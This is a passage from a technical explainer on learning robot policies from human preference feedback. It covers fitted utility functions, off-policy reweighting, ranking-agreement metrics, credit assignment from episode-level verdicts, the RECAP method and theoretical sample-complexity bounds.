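The estimate Ĵ can be wrong because the program averaged too few rollouts. In the example, a few runs may happen to spill less than usual. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and reducing it takes only more robot time or simulation.

Noise in the answers causes error in the weights. If eight of ten answers favour the drier run, the standard error of the weight is about 0.8, more than half the weight's value. With a hundred answers in the same proportion, it falls to 0.25. Sampling more rollouts does not reduce this error, because the program scores all of them with the same wrong weight. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* uses one number for how consistently a rater follows their own view and another for how close that view is to the true utility. Collecting more answers averages out a rater's inconsistency but does not correct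 a mistaken view.

Finally, the function may have the wrong form. Suppose the teacher doesn't mind a few drops but hates puddles. One policy spills half a millilitre every time, and another spills nothing in nine episodes out of ten and three millilitres in the tenth. The second policy spills less on average, so a function that penalizes every millilitre equally scores it higher, but the teacher would prefer the first. Collecting more answers and rollouts won't correct this error. A separate feature for large spills would, but the program needs more answers to estimate the weight of each added feature.

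### Early fitted methods

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), one of the two works that introduced the preference-based setting, fits a utility function to an expert's rankings. In each round, the robot demonstrates one new policy and the expert ranks it against those in an archive. The program fits the function to this ranking, searches for policies that score well on it, and chooses the next one to demonstrate, giving a bonus to behaviour that differs from the archive.

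To avoid features that depend on knowledge of the task, such as the distance to a goal, the program grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each rollout by the share of time it spent in each cluster. The fitted utility was a weighted sum of these shares. The program fitted the weights so that each rollout would score at least one point more than any rollout ranked below it, and it penalized shortfalls and large weights. This criterion differs from maximum likelihood but uses the same information.

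All the experiments were simulated, and a program supplied the expert's preferences. In the main experiment, a robot with eight short-range infrared sensors had to find its way through a maze. On average over 41 runs, it reached the end after the expert had ranked 39 policies. A version without a fitted function, in which the expert judged every candidate in the search, needed 140. In a second task, two robots had to explore an area while staying close together, and the fitted function reduced the number of rankings by a factor of about ten.

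These savings depended on which features the function used. When the researchers fitted it to the weights of the robot's neural network instead of the robot's behaviour, the advantage in the maze disappeared. Two networks with similar weights can behave very differently, so a linear function of the weights has the wrong form. Fitting a function also isn't always worthwhile. On a four-by-four grid, a search that ignored preferences and only looked for new behaviour found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for the fitted method. But in the maze, the same search did worse than either method that used preferences.

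Akrour and colleagues judged each policy by a single demonstration. They acknowledge that the robot's starting position can affect its recorded behaviour, so one rollout may represent a policy badly. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the same three researchers later described a method for working directly with a human expert. They tested the method in simulation and on a real e-puck, a small wheeled robot.

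Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, kept track of many possible answers instead of a single best fit. They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever rollout is closer to what that policy would do. If θ stands for the parameters of a possible target policy, and d(τ, θ) is the expected distance between a rollout and the target's own behaviour from the same starting state, then

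P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ((d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σᵣ)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the Bradley–Terry curve, and σᵣ measures the noise in the expert's answers. The program starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over θ that favours small parameters. Multiplying the prior by the probability of every answer so far and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution. The posterior has no simple formula, so the program draws a large sample of policies from it and chooses the most probable one as the learner's policy.

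The spread of this sample shows how uncertain the program still is, which can guide the choice of questions. Wilson and colleagues tested two rules:

- *Query by disagreement* draws a starting state and two policies from the posterior. If the policies behave differently enough from that state, the expert compares their rollouts. Otherwise the program tries another state.
- *Expected belief change* generates many possible comparisons and asks about the one whose answer should change the posterior most, averaged over the answers the expert might give. It takes about ten times as much computation.

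The tests used four standard control problems. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine must drive a car out of a valley, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked better than 500 random ones. Many of the random questions showed nearly identical behaviour. The selection rules also helped with balancing a pole on a cart, but they made little difference for a bicycle or a two-link acrobat robot. For the robot, 25 random questions were enough to find the target policy.

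As in the first slider tests, a program answered all the questions according to the model that the learner assumed. Most clips were only about ten steps long, so the comparisons did not cover whole episodes. The model also defines good behaviour as closeness to one target policy. It would not fit an expert well if they wanted the cup delivered in any safe way, because a safe run along a different path would count as poor.

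### Reusing old rankings for a new policy

A teacher who prefers a rollout in which a cup doesn't spill to one in which it does will have that preference whichever policy carries the cup. Old rankings can therefore still help fit a utility function, as long as the teacher's standards have not changed and the new policy's rollouts are similar enough to the ranked ones for the function to score them. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* uses earlier comparisons to form a prior over the utility weights, then updates it with comparisons of new rollouts. The earlier comparisons consistently brought the final policy closer to the best possible one, and the gain was larger when the program was also given the earlier rater's level of competence.

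A win rate is harder to reuse because it belongs to a particular pair of policies. The usual correction is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to old rollouts that the new policy would have produced more often. The weight of a rollout is

weight(τ) = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_H|s_H) / π_old(a_H|s_H)]

The physics of the task affects the probability of a rollout equally under both policies, so it cancels out. The correction requires a record of the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

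A rollout's weight is the product of H ratios, so small differences between the policies compound. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a rollout, the ratio is 1.1 at every step, and after 100 steps the weight is about 13,800. A ratio of 0.9 at every step gives a weight of about 0.00003. A few rollouts with very large weights can therefore dominate the estimate.

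How soon this happens depends on how far the policy has changed. A common rule of thumb estimates how many new rollouts a set of old ones is equivalent to by dividing the number of old rollouts by their average squared weight. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.55. After 100 steps, 100 old rollouts are equivalent to about 37 new ones, which is still useful. If the new policy chooses the first action with probability 0.8, it takes about 22 old rollouts to match one new rollout after ten steps, about 470 after 20 steps, and more than 20 trillion after 100 steps.

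*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of rollouts needed can grow as 2^H, even for a popular variant that accepts some bias to get more stable estimates. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a result showing that exponential growth is unavoidable for the basic method under some additional assumptions.

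One way to avoid the long product is to weight the reward at each step only by the ratios up to that step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this does not always reduce the variance in finite-length episodes. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) instead compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Both approaches need a reward for every step, which a ranking of whole episodes doesn't supply unless the program first splits the utility over the steps.

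The product is not a problem when each episode is a single decision. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies a language model that gives several responses to a question for a person to rank. It treats each response as a single action and estimates how often another model's first choice would also be the person's favourite. A fitted model of preferences gives good estimates if its form is right. Reweighting doesn't depend on that form, but it is unreliable when the two language models differ greatly. A *doubly robust* estimate uses the fitted model and corrects it with reweighted rankings. It is correct on average if either the fitted model or the recorded probabilities are right.

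Bhargava and colleagues improved this further by reweighting the set of responses offered instead of their order, since the person's choice depends only on the set. In tests with artificial data, the combined method with this improvement came closest to the true values. Long episodes are still a problem, because the probability of a complete cup run is still a product over all its steps.

### Checking the function on rankings it has not seen

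A utility function can fit the teacher's rankings it was trained on and still rank other rollouts badly. A researcher can test this by leaving some of the teacher's rankings out of the fitting and comparing them with the function's rankings. It's best to hold back whole rollouts and not just pairs, because a held-back pair isn't entirely new if both of its rollouts appeared in other pairs used for fitting.

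Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) for such comparisons. It is a version of Kendall's tau-b, an older measure of agreement between rankings:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the function ties, and Y counts those that only the person ties. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it equals twice the share of pairs in agreement, minus one, so 80% agreement gives 0.6.

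A correct utility function can still score below 1. If noise makes the teacher pick the run with lower utility in a fifth of the comparisons, even the true utility function would score only about 0.6 on average. The score also varies by chance, with a standard error of about 0.11 for 50 independent comparisons at this noise level.

The choice of rollouts matters too, since a function may be accurate for one kind of behaviour and wrong for another. Muslimani and colleagues recommend visibly different rollouts and collect them from partly trained policies with different rewards. In their small grid world, where the learner had to find food and water, scores from 12 such rollouts correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but a real robot task may need more than 12.

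Eleven practitioners of reinforcement learning used the same grid world to choose between pairs of reward functions. With the coefficient, they picked the function that trained better policies 93% of the time, compared with 65% without it. The ranking they had to match came from a formula, not a human expert.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) relied more on human judgments. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function by hand to match these preferences. Six of them saw the coefficient on screen, and the policies trained on their rewards landed on the target 63% of the time on average. The other five saw only the scores of the individual clips, and their average was 20%. The difference was statistically significant, but the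 groups were very small. Because the first group saw the coefficient while adjusting the weights, it was not an independent test of the result.

The researchers then had a program fit the same eight weights to all 148 human comparisons. Weights fitted by maximum likelihood led to successful landings 50% of the time, and weights fitted by directly maximising a smoothed version of the coefficient led to successful landings 70% of the time. With ten training runs for each method, this difference was not significant. The simulator's own reward led to success every time. A modest number of human comparisons therefore produced an objective that was useful but fell well short of the intended one.

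The two methods differ in how they penalize the reward function for answers it cannot fit. Under maximum likelihood, the penalty for contradicting an answer keeps growing with the size of the predicted difference, while under the smoothed coefficient it levels off. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers labelled 1,429 comparisons by lap time and fitted a single weight, for progress along the track. Conflicting answers held the weight at 0.5 under maximum likelihood, but it reached 7.0 with the smoothed coefficient. The policies trained on these rewards took 278 and 271 seconds per lap, respectively.

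Kharyal and colleagues used the coefficient to compare learned reward functions with the simulator's score. Their rating method, R4, agreed best with the simulator on two of three tasks, with coefficients of 0.72 for walking and 0.63 for standing. On the third task, running, R4 reached 0.60 and one of the methods based on pairs reached 0.88. They calculated these coefficients on rollouts from training, so the results don't show how well the functions rank unfamiliar behaviour.

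A reward function can score perfectly on new rollouts and still rank policies differently than people would. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a reward function assigns 10 to a safe drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A person would put these three outcomes in the same order, so the coefficient is 1. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average reward of 4, which ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. With the other two rewards fixed, average reward would match that preference only if a crash scored below −90.

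Adding the risky policy to the comparison as a fourth option exposes the error. The function then orders five of the six pairs as the person does, and the coefficient falls to 0.67. In practice, a teacher could compare two groups of ten runs, one from each policy, and choose the policy they would rather have. Such comparisons test whether the function gets the size of the differences right, which matters when a program averages utilities to estimate J.

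## How can one verdict per episode teach individual steps?

A robot arm carries a full cup twice, taking 200 steps each time. In the second run, the wrist tilts at step 40, the water starts to slosh, and some spills at step 150. The teacher prefers the first run, but that preference doesn't show that the action at step 40 was the mistake and the other 199 were fine. Working out which actions caused the outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

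The mistake that causes a failure often happens before the step where the failure becomes visible. *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper by the robotics company Physical Intelligence about its own model, gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter (the handled holder for ground coffee) into an espresso machine. The robot may have caused the problem much earlier by grasping the portafilter at the wrong angle.

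The crudest solution is to treat all the actions in an episode alike. A *policy gradient* method can do this by making every action in a good episode more likely and every action in a bad one less likely. Over many episodes the errors tend to cancel, because harmful actions occur mostly in bad episodes, while harmless ones occur in both. But this takes a lot of data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) point out that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

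### Fitting a reward to every step

One remedy assumes that the utility of a rollout is a sum of rewards, one for each step:

U(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

The program never observes these rewards, but it can search for rewards whose sums agree with the teacher's verdicts. Efroni and colleagues did this for a teacher who scores each episode. The program counts how often each combination of state and action occurred in the episode. Apart from noise, the score should equal the sum of each count times its unknown reward, so each episode supplies one equation. The program then uses *least squares* to choose the rewards that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large rewards.

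Suppose only tilts and jerks lower the utility of a cup run. A run with two tilts and one jerk has a utility of −5, and so does a run with one tilt and three jerks. Many pairs of penalties fit either run alone, but only a penalty of 2 per tilt and 1 per jerk fits both.

If the teacher ranks runs instead of scoring them, the program can fit the step rewards by maximum likelihood, as it would any other utility function. Each comparison then gives information about the difference between the two runs' counts.

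The method can separate two causes only if one sometimes occurs without the other. If the arm jerks exactly once whenever it tilts, the data determine only the combined negative reward for a tilt and a jerk, and the penalty on large rewards splits it equally between them. More episodes from the same policy won't help. Separating them requires runs in which the arm tilts without jerking or jerks without tilting.

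The totals also don't always show which step incurred a penalty. If every tilt leads to a spill, deducting 3 points for the tilt gives every rollout the same total as deducting them for the spill. Both versions favour the same policies, so the objective is right either way. But if the program deducts the points at the spill, the learner still has to discover that an action 110 steps earlier caused it.

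### Averaging the outcomes of episodes that share a step

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, use a simpler rule that requires no fitted reward model. They give each step the average outcome of all the past episodes that contain it:

r_g(s, a) = (sum of R(τ) over episodes τ that contain s and a) / N(s, a)

Here R(τ) is the score of an episode, rescaled so that the worst episode so far has 0 and the best has 1, and N(s, a) is the number of episodes that contain the step. Suppose the arm gripped the cup too high in four of ten episodes, which scored 0.4 on average, and gripped it properly in the other six, which averaged 0.8. The high grip gets a reward of 0.4 and the proper grip 0.8, although nobody commented on the grip itself. A movement that occurred in all ten episodes gets their average score, 0.64.

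The rule effectively divides each episode's score evenly among its steps, then averages each step's share over many episodes. The researchers call this *return smoothing* in the space of trajectories, because the learner judges a rollout partly by the outcomes of other rollouts that cross its path. The averages change as the policy improves and new episodes come in.

In a 50-by-50 grid world, the learner received one score at the end of each 150-step episode, based on its distance from the goal. Over 15,000 episodes, useful rewards emerged along the diagonal path from start to goal, and the learner did better with these rewards than with the original score. The rewards remained inaccurate in the far corners, which the learner didn't need to visit.

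Gangwani and colleagues also tested the rule on simulated walking and balancing tasks, again with the whole score given at the end. States almost never repeat exactly in such tasks, so each step received the score of its own episode, and the network that predicted future reward averaged these scores across similar steps. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned nothing useful from the end-of-episode score alone. With the averaged rewards, it learned faster than two competing approaches that each had to train an additional network to produce step rewards, though one of them had no results for three of the tasks.

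The simulator supplied every score, so these results do not show how well the rule works with human judgments. The rule also needs a number for each episode. If people rank episodes instead, the program must first fit a utility function or convert the ranks into scores. The researchers argue informally that the process should keep improving the policy, but leave a proof to later work.

An average outcome can also make a good action look bad. Suppose the arm tilts the cup and then levels it again. Levelling occurs only in runs that contain a tilt, so its average outcome is low even though leaving the cup tilted would have been worse. A fair comparison is with the expected outcome once the cup was tilted.

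### Reading progress from a value function

A *value function*, V(s), predicts how well an episode will turn out from state s. In chess, it might give the probability of winning from the current position. A good move raises the prediction and a bad move lowers it, so the change after each move can serve as a verdict on it.

Suppose V gives the probability that the cup will arrive full. V starts at 0.9, falls to 0.4 when the wrist tilts at step 40, and stays there until the water spills at step 150, when it falls to zero. The tilt therefore gets slightly more of the blame than the spill. If the arm instead levels the cup and V rises to 0.8, the levelling gets credit for the recovery. The changes in V always add up to the difference between the final outcome and the first prediction.

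The program learns V by training a network to predict, from each state in a finished episode, how that episode ended. If earlier runs with a tilted cup usually ended in a spill, V will be low for a tilted cup. This works only if the state contains the relevant facts. If the camera cannot show the angle of the portafilter in the gripper, V will fall only when the insertion fails, and the program will attribute the failure to the wrong action.

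### RECAP on real robots

Physical Intelligence used a value function in this way to train π∗0.6, which makes coffee, folds laundry and assembles boxes. It is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that converts camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into motor commands. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the training method, RECAP (reinforcement learning with experience and corrections via advantage-conditioned policies). They first trained the networks on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of the target task. After that, they repeated this loop once or twice for each task:

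1. The robot attempts the task. In some episodes an expert operator watches and takes over the arms when something goes wrong.
2. A person labels each finished episode as a success or a failure.
3. The program converts the label into rewards. Every step before the last costs 1 point. The last step earns 0 if the episode succeeded and a large penalty if it failed.
4. A value function learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards from the images and the instruction. For an episode that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps still to go.
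5. The program calculates the *advantage* of each action, which measures how much better the following steps went than the value function had predicted.
6. Actions above a threshold get a positive mark and the rest a negative one. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own episodes were positive. The operator's corrections are always positive.
7. The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, with the mark as an extra input. In use it always receives the positive mark, and so produces the kind of action that earlier led to better progress.

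The advantage in step 5 looks 50 steps ahead, or about a second at the robot's rate of 50 commands per second:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+49}) + V(s_{t+50}) − V(s_t)

If the cup run is going normally at step 40, V is −160 because 160 steps remain. At step 90 it is −110. The 50 steps in between subtract 50 points, so the advantage is −50 − 110 + 160 = 0, which means the run went as predicted. If the wrist instead tilts at step 40, and V falls to −300 by step 90 because a failure has become more likely, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 160 = −190. The spill happens outside the 50-step window, but the drop in V still penalizes the tilt for it.

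Amin and colleagues measured the success rate and the number of successes per hour, or throughput. Human raters judged the test episodes on several quality criteria, which the researchers combined into one success label. The gains below are relative to the same model trained only on demonstrations:

| Task | Time limit | Data from the robot's own attempts | Data with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
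| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 episodes in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by about 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 episodes | 287 episodes | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 episodes | 429 episodes | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
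| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | 600 episodes in each of two rounds | 360 episodes in each round | Throughput about doubled after the second round, following a drop after the first |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours. In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that a training round needed an average of about 200 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

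These are large gains from a few hundred labelled episodes per task, but they did not come from the labels alone. Three of the four tasks also used corrections, which are per-step feedback. The T-shirt task used none, so it is the cleanest test of episode labels. Its success rate passed 90% after one round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. Measuring speed does not require a teacher, and the preference for speed came from the one-point penalty that the researchers had put into the reward.

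In another test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, a task on which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds with 600 episodes each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers present this as learning without interventions. However, the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so the result is weaker evidence for learning from outcomes alone.

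The experiments also don't isolate the effect of credit assignment. RECAP did much better on the T-shirt task than two other ways of training the policy, but both of those also used advantages from a value function. A more direct test would give every action in an episode the same mark, based on the final label, and compare the result with RECAP's. The published examples do suggest that the value function responds at sensible moments. For instance, its prediction drops when an arm crumples a folded shirt and when the robot tips over a water filter.

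RECAP uses success labels, not rankings. To use rankings, a program could fit a utility function to the teacher's rankings, score each episode with it, and train the value function on those scores. Any errors in the utility function would then affect the value function.

### Showing the teacher shorter clips

A researcher can cut the rollouts into clips and ask the teacher to compare those, instead of relying on the program to divide up a verdict. If the teacher prefers one 25-step clip to another, the reason must lie in those 25 steps. Two 200-step rollouts also yield eight pairs of clips, so the teacher gives eight answers in the time it takes to watch both rollouts, plus the time needed to decide.

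An experiment by Gangwani and colleagues suggests that scoring shorter clips helps learning. On two simulated locomotion tasks, they withheld the simulator's reward and gave the accumulated sum every k steps, much as if a teacher had scored clips of length k. Learning became progressively worse as k increased.

In that experiment, the sum for each stretch of steps was exact, but a human teacher may have to guess. A teacher who watches only steps 26 to 50 of the cup run sees a tilted wrist and a full cup, and can't tell whether the tilt matters because the spill comes 100 steps later. If the guess is wrong, the program gets a wrong verdict on those specific steps, and more clips of the same kind will repeat the error.

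The best clip length depends on how soon mistakes show. A walking robot usually stumbles within a second or two of a bad stride, so a short clip can show both. In coffee making, a bad grasp may not cause trouble until much later. A teacher who has watched the whole episode can judge a clip from it in hindsight, but clips then no longer save viewing time.

### What a single verdict costs in theory

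Theorists have asked how many more episodes a learner needs if it gets one verdict per episode instead of a reward at every step. Efroni and colleagues studied a learner that receives only the sum of its rewards for each episode, and proved that its total regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. They treat a policy as a choice of how often to visit each state and action. This makes the expected score a sum of unknown rewards weighted by those frequencies, and known methods can learn such sums while still trying uncertain options.

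In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) reduced the feedback to one label per episode, good or bad. They assumed that the labels follow a probability model with unknown parameters, and gave an efficient algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Neither result shows exactly how many more episodes a learner needs when step rewards are missing. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) answers this for *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of episodes and cannot collect more. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and an episode's label equals the sum of these rewards on average. To get within ε of the best possible total, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes. With step rewards, the known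 lower bound is H³/ε². Both figures omit constants, and the first also omits logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour.

For a task with 20 steps and an ε of 2, a tenth of the maximum total, the two expressions give 40,000 and 2,000. These figures show how quickly the requirements can diverge, but they are not predictions for a real robot. The gap is a factor of H only if some method with step rewards reaches the lower bound.

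A chain of H steps, each with two possible actions that affect the reward but not what happens next, shows where the H⁴ comes from. To find the better action at a given step, the program compares the average labels of episodes that took each action there. A label can lie anywhere from 0 to H, so with n episodes these averages may be uncertain by about H/√n. The program cannot reliably detect a reward difference smaller than this, so it may choose wrongly at a large share of the H steps. The total loss is about H × H/√n, or H²/√n. Setting this equal to ε gives n = H⁴/ε².

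If the program received a separate reward for every step of this chain, the noise in each would be at most about 1. The same calculation then gives a total loss of H/√n, so the program would need only H²/ε² episodes. (The general lower bound with step rewards is higher because it also covers problems that are hard for other reasons.) More consistent labels also help, since halving their scatter in this chain cuts the number of episodes needed to a quarter.

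Ren and Xie constructed an algorithm to show that H⁴/ε² episodes are also enough. It fits step rewards and a value function together, and it is pessimistic: when several explanations fit the data, it evaluates a policy by an unfavourable one. This prevents a policy from looking good merely because the data contain little information about it.

The same algorithm works for pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry model in place of least squares, and the leading dependence on H stays the same, because choosing a policy requires only the differences between totals. The result assumes a fixed comparison model, and its constants depend on how that model behaves over the whole range of totals from 0 to H, so they may change as episodes get longer. Under Bradley–Terry, for instance, the teacher's choice is almost certain whether the totals differ by 10 or by 15, so it hardly helps to distinguish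 the two cases.

### When only complete success counts

Learning can become far harder if utility is not a sum over steps. For example, an episode might count as a success only if every step succeeds, as with a combination lock that has two settings per dial. Ren and Xie proved that an offline learner may then need on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million.

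When the dials are set at random, each episode has a one in 2^H chance of opening the lock, so nearly all the labels are identical. A failure rules out only one combination and doesn't show whether one dial was wrong or all twenty. Marking every dial would reveal the whole combination in a single attempt, and a label that counted the correct dials would also make the search much easier.

Real robots rarely start from random behaviour. If demonstrations have taught a policy to get each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the task in about 36% of episodes. Successes are then common enough to learn from. RECAP starts from such a policy, which helps explain how it can use success labels.

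Rankings can help because a teacher can compare two failures. A run in which the arm drops the cup just before reaching the table is closer to success than one in which it never grips the cup. Ranking the first run higher gives the learner credit for partial progress, whereas a success label would mark both runs as failures. This only works if the teacher ranks by progress. If the teacher considers all failures equally bad, comparing them adds no information.

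### Learning by collecting new episodes

A learner that collects its own episodes can test which steps matter. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the learner follows its new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, with one episode for each h from 1 to H. For the cup, the new policy might control the arm up to step 39 in one episode and up to step 40 in another. If the outcomes differ consistently over many rounds, the action at step 40 is the likely cause.

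With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of C·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the functions it has to learn and C measures how hard it is for one dataset to cover the behaviour of all the policies under consideration. Because the offline results use a different scale, their powers of H are not directly comparable with this H³. The researchers also extended the method to pairwise preferences, where it is equally efficient.

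Their algorithm also fits the step rewards and the value function together. Chen and colleagues show that the seemingly simpler method of fitting the rewards first, then exploring based on that fit, can fail completely. Several reward functions may explain the episodes so far. If the program picks a wrong one, the resulting policy may avoid the states that would expose the error, in which case no number of further episodes will correct it.

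They also found that learning from only the total reward can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when each episode has just two steps. In their example, the learner already knows how actions lead to states, and each reward is a simple nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. The learner needs about d²/ε² episodes if it sees the reward for each step, but the number grows exponentially in d if it sees only the total, because the sum of the two rewards lacks the structure that makes each one easy to learn by itself.

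### Where real tasks break the assumptions

Most of the favourable results require utility to be a sum of step rewards. A teacher who tolerates drops but hates puddles violates this assumption, because the penalty for the tenth spilled drop depends on the nine before it. Sometimes this can be fixed by adding information to the state, such as the amount of water already spilled, so that the reward for the next drop can depend on it. People may still not judge whole episodes by anything like a sum.

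The methods also assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what follows. Amin and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it is not true in general. For example, a camera image may not show how full a cup is or whether a screw is loose.

The offline guarantees also require the data to cover what the best policy would do. If the arm has never gripped the cup low, the program cannot learn that a low grip works better, however it divides credit among past actions. The theory assumes that the program's family of reward functions includes the true one, or one close to it, and that the teacher's errors follow a known model or average out. A teacher who consistently overlooks small tilts violates the last assumption, and the program will learn that small tilts do not matter.

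## How does a learner train on an objective fitted to rankings?

A teacher might compare twenty runs of the cup-carrying arm in a session, but the learner may need thousands to improve, so the fitted reward model scores the rest. In each round of training, the learner performs more runs, the teacher ranks some of them, and the program refits the reward model and changes the policy to raise the average score of its runs.

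### The policy gradient

A policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To improve the policy, the program has to know how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective J. The *policy gradient* supplies this:

∇J(π) = E[(U(τ) − b) × (∇ln π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇ln π(a_H|s_H))]

∇ is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. The *baseline*, b, is typically the average utility of recent rollouts. With this baseline, the formula makes the actions of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely, in proportion to how far each rollout's utility is from the average. In practice, the program uses the fitted utility Û instead of U and replaces the expectation with a Monte Carlo estimate from sampled rollouts.

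Lambert (2025) derives the formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. J is the sum of each rollout's probability times its utility, over all possible rollouts. Changing the policy changes only the probabilities. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of J is also an average over rollouts, which the program can estimate by sampling. The logarithm of a rollout's probability is a sum of terms for the starting state, the policy's actions and the physical results of those actions. Only the action terms depend on the policy's parameters, so the program doesn't need to model the physics, such as how water sloshes in a cup.

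Suppose a smooth run, a jerky run and a spilling run have fitted utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting a baseline of 1 gives them weights of +1, 0 and −1. Adding ten to every utility would leave these weights the same, which is useful because rankings don't determine such a constant. Without a baseline, utilities of 12, 11 and 10 would make the actions in all three runs more likely, even the spilling one. Training would still favour the smooth run over enough samples, because a fixed baseline makes each gradient estimate less noisy without changing the average.

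A single update is usually small. Suppose the arm can start gently or abruptly, and one parameter θ sets the probability of a gentle start to 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = 0, both starts are equally likely. If one gentle run scores 2 and one abrupt run scores 1, their weights are +0.5 and −0.5, and the estimated slope is 0.25. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.25, which raises the probability of a gentle start from 0.50 to 0.56.

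The formula averages over the current policy's rollouts, so strictly speaking every update requires new rollouts. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used variant, takes several steps on the same batch but gives no further credit for changing an action's probability beyond a set limit. With a limit of 20%, if an action in a good rollout had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 earns nothing more. This keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the rollouts.

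### The deep-learning version

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the loop up to deep neural networks. The learner started with random behaviour. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, a tie or "can't tell". The program discarded the "can't tell" answers and used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward for each step to the rest. It also assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Acting, comparing and refitting ran at the same time.

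The researchers wanted the comparisons to be the only source of information about the goal, so they blacked out the scores in the Atari games. They also removed the rule that ends an episode when a simulated robot falls over, since the learner could infer from it that falling is bad.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. A scripted teacher, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, served as a benchmark for the human answers. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient on most tasks, but people did better than the script when a four-legged robot had to walk, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer an upright robot. With 1,400 scripted answers, the learner did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers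 suggest this was because the fitted reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

Seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human comparisons each. Learners trained on human answers usually did about as well as learners trained on the same number of scripted answers, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as learners trained on 40% fewer scripted answers. In Q*bert, the learner trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers led to better play than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car.

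These comparisons between people and scripts are rough. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, while the scripted results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers gave the answers for two of the robot tasks, and contractors gave them for the others.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. During that time, the learner practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers gave the feedback and judged the results themselves, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement.

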